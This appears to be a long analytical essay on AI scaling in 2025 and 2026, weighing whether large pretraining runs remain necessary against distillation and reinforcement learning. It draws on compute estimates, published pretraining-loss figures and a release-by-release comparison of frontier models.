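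Meta's training mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times as much as pretraining a student of Maverick's size on the same text. Epoch AI estimates somewhat more compute for Behemoth, over three times GPT-4's.

Producing Behemoth's probabilities for 30 trillion tokens would alone take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the compute used to pretrain Maverick, the student. Meta avoided most of this by distilling during pretraining, because Behemoth had to process most of the text for its own training and the same computation supplied Maverick's targets. Meta reported substantial improvements in quality, but it published no comparison with a Maverick trained without a teacher, so outsiders don't know how large the gain was.

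Meta never released Behemoth. It had claimed that the model beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but in May it postponed the release to "fall or later", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, wrote that by July the model had finished training, but Meta was holding it back because of poor internal performance and had reportedly considered abandoning it. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, judges the whole family a failure. Meta's next model, the closed Muse Spark, came a year after Llama 4, according to *Life After Llama*.

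Behemoth shows that a developer can use a large model as a teacher before it is ready for customers, even if it never is. But Behemoth is poor evidence that the teaching was worth the money, since neither it nor its students led the field.

### What other developers report

Google makes the strongest claim for large teachers. Dean said that "you have to have the frontier model" before you can distil it into a smaller one. He said that for several generations, each new version of Flash, Google's small model, had matched or beaten the previous version of Pro, its larger one. He also said that Google has some internal models that it does not necessarily plan to release. Google sells distillation to customers too, through Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, which trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on the answers and raw reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

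Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) likewise states that frontier developers "routinely distill their own models" into cheaper versions. Neither company reports how much a student gains from a larger teacher. Flash's progress could also come from better data, model design and RL.

Open-weight developers disclose more, and most of their recent teacher models are no larger than the students. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reviewed their technical reports. Google's open Gemma 3 did learn from a large teacher, and DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 generated. But in 2026 developers mostly used distillation to deal with a side effect of RL, in which skills learned in one stage of training fade during the next.

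DeepSeek trained a separate expert in each subject for V4, then merged them into one model through on-policy distillation. Nvidia used more than ten such specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5's developers used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore abilities it had lost. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports substantial gains from on-policy distillation in Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5. Thinking Machines Lab found that an 8-billion-parameter teacher worked slightly better for its student than the 32-billion-parameter teacher it used for the cost estimate.

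The popularity of distillation in 2026 is weak evidence for larger pretraining runs, because the teacher can be a specialist the same size as its student, and making one takes only more RL. The claims that GPT-4.5 taught GPT-4o, that Anthropic kept Claude 3.5 Opus to teach its smaller models, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 taught Opus 5 are all inferences by outsiders.

### Spreading the teacher's cost

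Whether a teacher is worth pretraining depends on what the developer would have done without it. The table assumes a teacher with 288 billion active parameters and a student with 17 billion, each pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. It uses 6 FLOP per active parameter for each pretraining token and 2 for each token served to users. Totals are in units of 10^25 FLOP and exclude RL and the small amount of extra compute needed to distill during pretraining.

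| Tokens served | Pretrain and serve the large model | Pretrain both, serve the small one | Pretrain and serve the small one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 200 trillion | 16.7 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 trillion | 120 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

If the developer already has the large model, distilling it is an easy decision. After about 6 trillion tokens, serving the student instead saves as much compute as its pretraining used. That takes 31 hours at the traffic Pope assumed for one frontier model. An estimate published in Transformer put serving at 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a model that takes less compute to serve can free many chips.

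Pretraining a large model only to teach smaller ones is much harder to justify. At 200 trillion tokens of traffic, the teacher multiplies total compute by about six. At 2,000 trillion, which is more than a year of Pope's traffic, it still adds over 70%. The teacher has to improve the student enough to justify that extra compute.

The developer could also use the same compute to train the student directly. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, Behemoth's pretraining compute would be enough for about 38 billion RL rollouts of 10,000 tokens on the student, roughly 7,000 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. The student would probably approach its RL ceiling long before using them all, which is the best argument for using some of the compute on a teacher.

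Few developers have to decide whether to pretrain a large model only for teaching, because they can sell it as well. Anthropic sells Fable 5 alongside the cheaper Opus 5, which scored higher on eight of Anthropic's 13 benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026). Several smaller models can also learn from the same large one, as Scout and Maverick did.

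### Does the teacher's compute belong to the student?

A student model's total training compute depends heavily on how its teacher's compute is counted, a question Epoch AI raises. In the Llama 4 example, the student's own pretraining takes 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the compute used to produce the teacher's probabilities brings the total to 2.0 × 10^25. Adding half of the teacher's pretraining instead, for a teacher with two students, brings it to 2.9 × 10^25. Adding all of the teacher's pretraining brings it to 5.5 × 10^25, 18 times the student's own run.

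An estimate of what one more small model costs a developer that already has a teacher should leave out the cost of pretraining the teacher. But an assessment of whether progress still requires large pretraining runs should include that full cost if the student could not have been as good without the teacher. Otherwise, a developer could appear to have stopped scaling by releasing ever smaller models while pretraining a larger teacher each year.

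McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 leaves this possibility open, since a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could have learned from a teacher trained with more. Anthropic has not said that this happened.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) raises a similar objection to DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, calling it misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly extracted from American models.

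### What students fail to learn

Even a well-taught student can store fewer rare facts than a larger teacher. Based on the slope Li measured across open models, a student with 400 billion total parameters would score about 11 points lower on obscure questions than a teacher with 2 trillion.

On-policy distillation is particularly bad at adding knowledge, because the teacher can grade only what the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a student with no knowledge of a subject may start with no chance of writing the relevant words, so the lab first trains its students on text about the subject. But students trained on teacher-written text can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

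Opus 5 recalls facts less well than Fable 5 and hallucinates more, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A smaller model would probably show this pattern whether or not a larger one had taught it. A developer whose customers need broad recall without search therefore has a reason to serve the large model itself.

### Distilling a rival's model

A developer can also use a teacher that someone else paid for. In *What I learned this week*, Patel supposed that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of what is valuable in a frontier model, though he said he had no idea whether that was the right number. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $25 million, an eighth of the $200 million pretraining budget in Epoch AI's illustration.

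The alleged campaigns seem to have been smaller. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that OpenAI complained to Congress that month about DeepSeek's "efforts to free-ride". Anthropic later accused Alibaba too, bringing the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank study that calls the counts unverified.

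If each exchange held 10,000 output tokens, the 44.8 million exchanges would total about 450 billion tokens and cost $11 million at Patel's price. DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have cost less than $40,000.

How much the rivals gained is in dispute. The security agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development, but their advisory has errors or gaps. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't launch GPT-5 until August 2025. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, though the company could not quantify them.

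The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that the samples DeepSeek used in an RL-like process were too few to show a substantial effect, and that distillation matters mostly in fine-tuning, where it gives a model its first reasoning habits. In his Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he still accepts that distillation can help a developer catch up much faster.

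China rejects the distillation accusations, and American developers also train on output from Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Rivals still have to pretrain a base model or use someone else's. Even Patel's trillion tokens are only a thirtieth of the text in Meta's Llama 4 training mixture, and Klein attributed the abilities that distillation extracts to RL. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 with about a trillion parameters, far more than it would need just to imitate another model's behavior.

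The security agencies allege that its successor, Kimi K3, learned from Fable 5. SCSP puts K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5 at 163, but cautions that such scores cannot show how much of K3's performance came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering. Distillation's low cost makes it attractive to labs with smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

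Leading labs are trying to protect their large models from distillation. Fable 5 routes requests related to distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Patel doubts that such defences can work for long. Customers can ask a model to write out its thinking as part of the answer, and they can see a coding model's tool use on their own computers.

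### Who needs a large teacher

A company that isn't trying to lead the field does not need to pretrain a large teacher. It can distill a rival's model or start from an open one, as Cursor did, and it loses little except the chance to be first.

The leading developer has no better model to distill from, so any abilities its small models have that no existing model has must come from a larger model of its own or from more RL. Dean's claim that Google needs the frontier model first would make large runs necessary for the leader, but the same-size specialists of 2026 show that RL can also produce useful teachers. Distillation alone therefore makes large pretraining runs useful to developers with heavy traffic, but necessary only for a leader whose RL on the existing base has stopped producing new abilities worth passing on.

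Copying also weakens the leader's incentive to pay for such a run, because rivals can take some of the gains before the leader recovers its costs. A related worry is that small models will soon be good enough for most people. Dean responded that users keep asking for harder things as models improve. If he is right, a leader can still charge for its largest model during the months before smaller ones catch up.

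## What do the published pretraining-loss figures show?

For most of this dispute, outsiders had to judge the leading companies' base models from benchmark scores, prices and remarks at product launches. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Microsoft reported one figure of its own the next day, and Anthropic released a series on 4 December. Loss fell faster in 2026 than in earlier years at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so pretraining has not stalled, but it is much harder to tell whether larger runs produced the improvement.

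### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of their training data. The text of its essay gives rounded values for a few models, and 机器之心 lists more exact ones in its report on Jared Kaplan's reply. The last column of the table raises e to the power of minus the loss, which gives the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the actual next token.

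| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra the loss fell by about 0.15, so the newer model gives the correct token about 16% more probability on average. This gain compounds over longer passages, and at these averages GPT-6.2 Astra would give a line of 20 tokens about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 gives it. Much of a program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, is easy to predict, so most of the improvement probably comes from a minority of difficult tokens.

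Pachocki links levels of loss to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. His best example is OpenAI's test of its models on open problems in mathematics, which had been running for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Earlier models had attempted similar problems with large amounts of RL, so the example gives some support to the view that new scale-ups remain necessary.

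However, this is only one example, and OpenAI did not hold the other causes fixed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together but asks how much of this is because everything improves over time. The model that solved the problems probably had better RL than its predecessors as well as a better base model.

### How sharp was the acceleration?

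Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, with a break between them in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, more than a year of progress at the old rate and about two months at the new one. According to 机器之心, METR's plausible range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times.

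A single straight line for 2022 to 2025 hides how unevenly the loss fell. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then by only about 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so OpenAI probably built them on the same base model or two very similar ones. thezvi notes that there was little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026, the month of METR's break.

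This timing fits Mark Chen's account of OpenAI rebuilding its pretraining after concentrating on reasoning. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a recovery with a period when OpenAI relatively neglected pretraining. GPT-4.5 was the exception in that period. If only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are compared, the loss fell by about 0.017 a year between the first two and about 0.067 a year between the last two, or about four times as fast. thezvi puts GPT-5.5 at about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI seems to have needed more than a year to reach that loss again in a model it could serve widely.

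The Anthropic losses reported by 机器之心 fell more evenly, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. Dividing each yearly fall by the typical loss in its period removes the difference in units, but not the difference in data.

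| Company and period | Fall in loss per year | Fall as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | about 2% |
| OpenAI, since February 2026 | 0.156 | about 20% |
| Anthropic, March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.018 | about 6% |
| Anthropic, February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.025 | about 9% |
| Anthropic, April to November 2026 | 0.043 | about 18% |

Anthropic's rows are rougher than METR's fit because they use only the first and last model in each period. The last row also depends on an unreleased model. Among released models, the loss fell by only 0.007 between Mythos Preview in April and Opus 5.5 in September, although Opus 5.5 is smaller than Anthropic's largest models. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached a similar pace by late 2026, and OpenAI's acceleration looks larger mainly because its earlier progress was slower.

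### Could the measurements be misleading?

According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may distort the comparison. thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its switch from cl100k, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, used for GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer and longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per old token equals about 0.96 per new token, and GPT-4o's 0.904 is an improvement of about 6% instead of less than 1%. In that case, OpenAI made more progress in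 2023 and 2024 than the chart suggests, and the later acceleration was smaller.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte when companies use different tokenizers. The conversion divides the loss by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) to get bits per token, then by the average number of bytes per token. If a token of code averages four bytes, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 becomes about 0.27 bits per byte. Splitting the same text into shorter tokens does not by itself lower this figure.

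The fall in loss began in 2026, so a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot explain it. Suleyman says that his company's MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and that its loss is directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's, which suggests that OpenAI kept the same tokenizer at least until GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of test data is a more serious problem. A developer that puts more code in its training mixture will usually lower its loss on code, even if the model gets no better at history or law. Raschka expects some future gains to come from "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on so little code that their loss on it is a poor guide to their general ability. It tested on its own codebase because it relies most on the losses measured there, and it did not publish losses on general text. Part of the fall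 in loss in 2026 could therefore come from a greater emphasis on programming, where the company most needed to compete.

For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) used benchmark scores instead of loss in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models on datasets from different years and judged that loss on one fixed dataset could not compare them fairly. OpenAI's training data has also changed since 2022, so its chart has the same weakness.

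Kaplan adds that several technical choices can change a base model's loss without making the model worse after RL. These include how far the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end of a run, whether it uses additional training objectives, and whether the test data is formatted differently from the training text. He was concerned that a developer might use such choices to stay under a cap on loss, but an honest developer can also shift its loss curve by changing its training recipe.

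These effects probably do not explain the whole acceleration. Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, on different data. Microsoft measured MAI-2 Base at 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, so a second developer improved on OpenAI's largest model of 2025. An independent measurement would be better, because Suleyman had a commercial interest in the result and other companies lack Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data. There is good evidence that base models became better at predicting code, but weaker evidence that they improved equally at everything else.

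### Loss and capability

Kaplan paired losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to support his objection that loss does not reflect RL. IT之家 reports the same pairs as 机器之心, with some scores rounded.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
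| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, though their pretraining losses were nearly the same. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a lower loss. Anthropic's scores rose 10.5 points across three Sonnet models in eight months, with no measurable change in loss. These comparisons are strong evidence that loss alone is a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

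Comparisons of GPT-4.5 with o1 and o3 are weak evidence against the view that new pretraining scale-ups remain necessary, because o1 and o3 had large-scale RL for reasoning and GPT-4.5 did not. GPT-4o also lacked that training, so it is a fairer comparison for the base model. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, though some of that gain may come from differences in training after pretraining.

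If the gains from the better base and from o3's RL added up, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have scored about 159. On Epoch AI's own index, where o3 scores 147, no model reached that level until GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. The estimate is rough, because the two indices differ by a couple of points for o3 and the gains may not add up. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, better pretraining also increased the gain from RL; if that held here, the estimate would be too low. The estimate suggests that a reasoning model on GPT-4.5's base could have put OpenAI most of a year ahead, but OpenAI could not have afforded it at the time.

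The scores also support the substitution view for a limited period. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was still close to GPT-4's at the end of that period. OpenAI therefore made rapid progress for most of a year with very little improvement in its base models. That progress could not have come from pretraining alone, though some of it came from letting models think longer on each question.

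Anthropic's 2026 models are harder to interpret because their loss and index scores mostly improved together. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss, 0.248 against 0.250. An unreleased model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower, probably because it received less or poorer later training. The unreleased November model had the lowest loss and the highest score, 186.3, or 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a score of 161 in an earlier version of its index and 169.9 in Kaplan's, so scores are comparable only within one version.

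According to 机器之心, METR found that the index had sped up much less than the improvement in OpenAI's loss, so the relationship between the two is not stable. One possible reason is that RL became less productive in 2026 and better base models made up the difference, which would favour the necessity view. Another is that a lower loss on code improves general ability less than Pachocki believes, which would favour the substitution view. The published figures are compatible with both explanations because neither company has reported how much RL each model received.

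### Better runs or bigger runs?

OpenAI plotted its losses against dates rather than training FLOP, so the chart doesn't show how much of the decline came from larger runs and how much from better data and methods. On a chart of loss against FLOP, larger runs alone would move a developer down a fixed curve, while better data and methods would lower the curve itself.

Outside estimates put GPT-4.5's compute at about ten times GPT-4's, and its loss was 0.034 lower. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, so the loss should have fallen by about 0.10, from 0.91 to 0.81. The actual fall was about a third of that, despite two years of better methods. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's figures for the claim that returns to pretraining were diminishing faster than expected.

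The evidence has several weaknesses. The tokenizer change may conceal some of GPT-4.5's improvement, and private code is a harsh test for a model whose advantages were mostly outside programming. The prediction also assumes that compute can remove all of the loss. If a loss of 0.6 is irreducible, the same exponent gives 0.31 × 0.89 + 0.6, or about 0.88, which matches GPT-4.5's actual loss.

The figures rule out compute as the sole cause of the later improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's. At GPT-4.5's rate of 0.034 for each tenfold increase in compute, that fall would have taken more than three further tenfold increases, to about 6 × 10^29 FLOP. Completing a run of that size in a year would require about 19 million chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. Better data and methods must account for much of the fall, unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually inefficient run.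 OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of the acceleration to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models.

Microsoft's result is consistent with this explanation. If each of its 16,000 chips sustained 10^15 operations a second for 38 days, the MAI-2 run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of Trevor Chow's estimate for GPT-4.5. The total would double if the reported chip count treats Nvidia's paired processors as single chips. In either case, Microsoft reached a much lower loss on OpenAI's code with less than half of GPT-4.5's compute. If Suleyman was right when he told his staff that MAI-2 used a quarter as much compute as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, that base took 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, similar to GPT-4.5.

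Patel and Han tested how much developers can gain without larger runs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published training recipe, which includes the model's architecture and learning-rate schedule. They trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvements in data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvements in recipes a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a developer in 2019 with about 1/44 of the compute. These runs were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP run, so the exact factors may not carry over to frontier models.

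Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP is the most direct evidence that a base model can improve without a record-breaking run. It doesn't rule out a scale-up, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the writer whom Willison quoted. At $2 per chip-hour, with each chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic could therefore have increased its pretraining compute almost fivefold and stayed under the threshold.

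A fivefold increase in compute would not fully explain the improvement. Opus 5.5's loss is 13% below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and under the 2020 scaling law a cut of that size would take about 16 times as much compute. If Opus 5.5 was one of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, better data and methods made training at least three times as efficient. This estimate relies on a guess about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute and on an exponent measured on much smaller models, but it agrees with Kaplan's statement that algorithms had become the main source of progress.

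The disclosure also covers only released models. Anthropic has not said how much compute it used for the November model, which has the lowest loss and highest index score of any Anthropic model. If that model or the largest Fable models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's best base models still came from its largest runs.

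## Which view do the frontier releases of 2025 and 2026 support?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their losses but not the compute behind them, so the figures cannot show how much the larger runs mattered. Model releases offer a separate test. Developers launched a new best model every few months in 2025 and 2026, and outsiders can ask whether each one had a new base model or an older one with more RL.

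### What each view predicts

Few people have stated either view as a forecast that could be proven wrong, so the predictions in this table are reconstructed from each side's arguments.

| Question | Necessity view | Substitution view |
|---|---|---|
| Which models set records? | Models with a new and larger base | Models with an unchanged base and more RL |
| What happens to gains on one base? | They fade from release to release | They continue at a steady pace |
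| What happens to pretraining compute? | Developers return to larger runs | It stays roughly flat |

If pretraining and RL are complements, releases should instead improve in steps, with quick gains after each new base model and slower ones until the next.

On 26 September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that a shortage of good text or RL tasks could limit growth in training compute, and that renewed growth might not last long. It also said the extra compute could go into either pretraining or RL, so the forecast could come true without supporting the view that new pretraining scale-ups remain necessary.

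That autumn, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would have occupied around half of them for three months. If he is right, the pause in pretraining growth came partly from a shortage of chips, which would end as new data centres opened.

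### The releases, one by one

The scores below are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models remain comparable after single benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI collected them on 1 September 2026, before the launches of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and they do not include Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the 90% intervals extend 1.5 to 3 points on either side of a score, so a gap of a point or two means little.

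| Release | Date | ECI | Base model | Where the information comes from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | Unchanged (DeepSeek-V3-Base) | DeepSeek's published compute | Substitution, but not a record |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Almost the same loss as GPT-4o | OpenAI's published losses | Substitution |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 146.9 | Probably Grok 3's base with very heavy RL | Outside inference | Neither |
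| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Probably GPT-4o's base; less total compute than GPT-4.5 | Outside inference; Epoch AI's estimate | Substitution |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Better pretraining, size undisclosed | A Google executive's post | Leans to necessity |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 153.3 | Possibly new; loss close to GPT-4's | Price and knowledge cutoff; published losses | Disputed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | none | New and larger, with a lower loss | Anthropic's model range and published losses | Necessity |
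| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 158.7 | New and probably larger | Price; OpenAI's statements | Leans to necessity |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | Anthropic's largest class of model | Anthropic's model range and price | Necessity |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | Aug 2026 | 155.2 | Apparently the same as in April | Version name | Leans to substitution, but not a record |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | none | Undisclosed; a later version has a much lower loss | OpenAI's published losses | Leans to necessity |
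| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | none | Lower loss than Mythos Preview, but a smaller model | Anthropic's published losses | Neither |

Through August 2025, the records came from models that probably had old base models. From November onwards, they came mostly from models with new or improved ones. For these later records to support the view that scale-ups remain necessary, the new base models must be larger as well as better, and outsiders have reasonable evidence of size for only a few of them.

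### OpenAI's long run on one base

OpenAI's releases between 2024 and late 2025 are the best evidence for the substitution view. GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 fifteen months later, while the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, only about 9 points more than GPT-4o. Less than seven weeks after its launch, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a cheaper model that also answers without reasoning first, and it scored 137.5.

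The rest of the industry followed a similar course. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year but often did not produce the best models, as with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The slower rate is a poor measure of what pretraining scale-ups can do, because OpenAI attempted only one large scale-up in those two years.

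The necessity view also predicts that gains will shrink over successive releases built on the same base model. The scores below follow three developers through several releases. The releases are grouped by base model, using version names for Moonshot and DeepSeek and outsiders' inferences for OpenAI, so some may have a different base than others in their group.

| Developer | Releases that probably share a base | Next release |
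|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 142.7, o3 147.1, GPT-5 150.0, GPT-5.1 149.6 | GPT-5.2 153.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 140.6, K2 Thinking 146.1, K2.5 148.2, K2.6 151.0, K2.7 Code 150.5 | Kimi K3 157.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 133.1, R1 139.7, R1 (May 2025) 142.0, V3.2-Exp 145.0, V3.2 146.5 | V4 Pro 149.2 |

OpenAI's scores rose 4.4 points between o1 and o3, 2.9 between o3 and GPT-5, and not at all between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Then GPT-5.2 added 3.7 points in four weeks. Moonshot's scores also levelled off before Kimi K3 added 6.8 points in five weeks. DeepSeek's scores were still rising at the end of the V3 series, but more slowly than at the start.

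This looks like the pattern one would expect if pretraining and RL are complements. But a developer preparing a new base has reason to move its RL compute and best researchers to it, so the last releases on the old base may have stalled because the developer stopped investing in them. K2.7 Code was also a specialised coding model, which a general index may undervalue. American security agencies allege that Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5. I would not infer a ceiling from these numbers alone, since no developer has published how much RL each release received.

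### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after one of the most expensive training runs of its time. Epoch AI puts the cost at around $500 million. Some observers credited xAI with a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer calls that claim dubious and notes that other estimates are nearer 10^26. For all this compute, Grok 4 only equalled o3, which was almost three months older, and four weeks later GPT-5 passed it by 3 points.

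The meaning of this result depends on how xAI used the compute, and accounts differ. Transformer describes Grok 4 as a model pretrained on more data than any other, which would make it a large pretraining run that failed to take the lead. According to a forum analysis, it was Grok 3's base, with about 3 trillion total parameters, plus a huge amount of RL. Toby Ord also believed that xAI had spent as much compute on RL as on pretraining. If so, the result is a reason for caution about scaling RL.

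The scores are fairly consistent with the warning that RL on a fixed base model gives diminishing returns. Grok 3 scored 139.1 and Grok 4 scored 146.9, a gain of 7.8 points. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points between V3 and R1 with an RL run that used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. If Ord was right, xAI's RL run used about 27 times as much compute relative to pretraining, for 1.2 more points. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek started from a lower score, where gains may come more easily, but it is hard to reconcile with gains from RL continuing at the same rate.

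Poor methods could also explain the result. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". According to the forum analysis, xAI also did not yet have enough rack-scale hardware to run RL efficiently on so large a model. Either way, Grok 4 counts against the simplest version of both views, that a developer can take the lead by adding compute to one stage of training.

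### The larger bases of 2026

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the first OpenAI reasoning model that most outsiders agree had a new and larger base. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman described the model, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Its jump on Li's test of obscure facts also fits a larger model.

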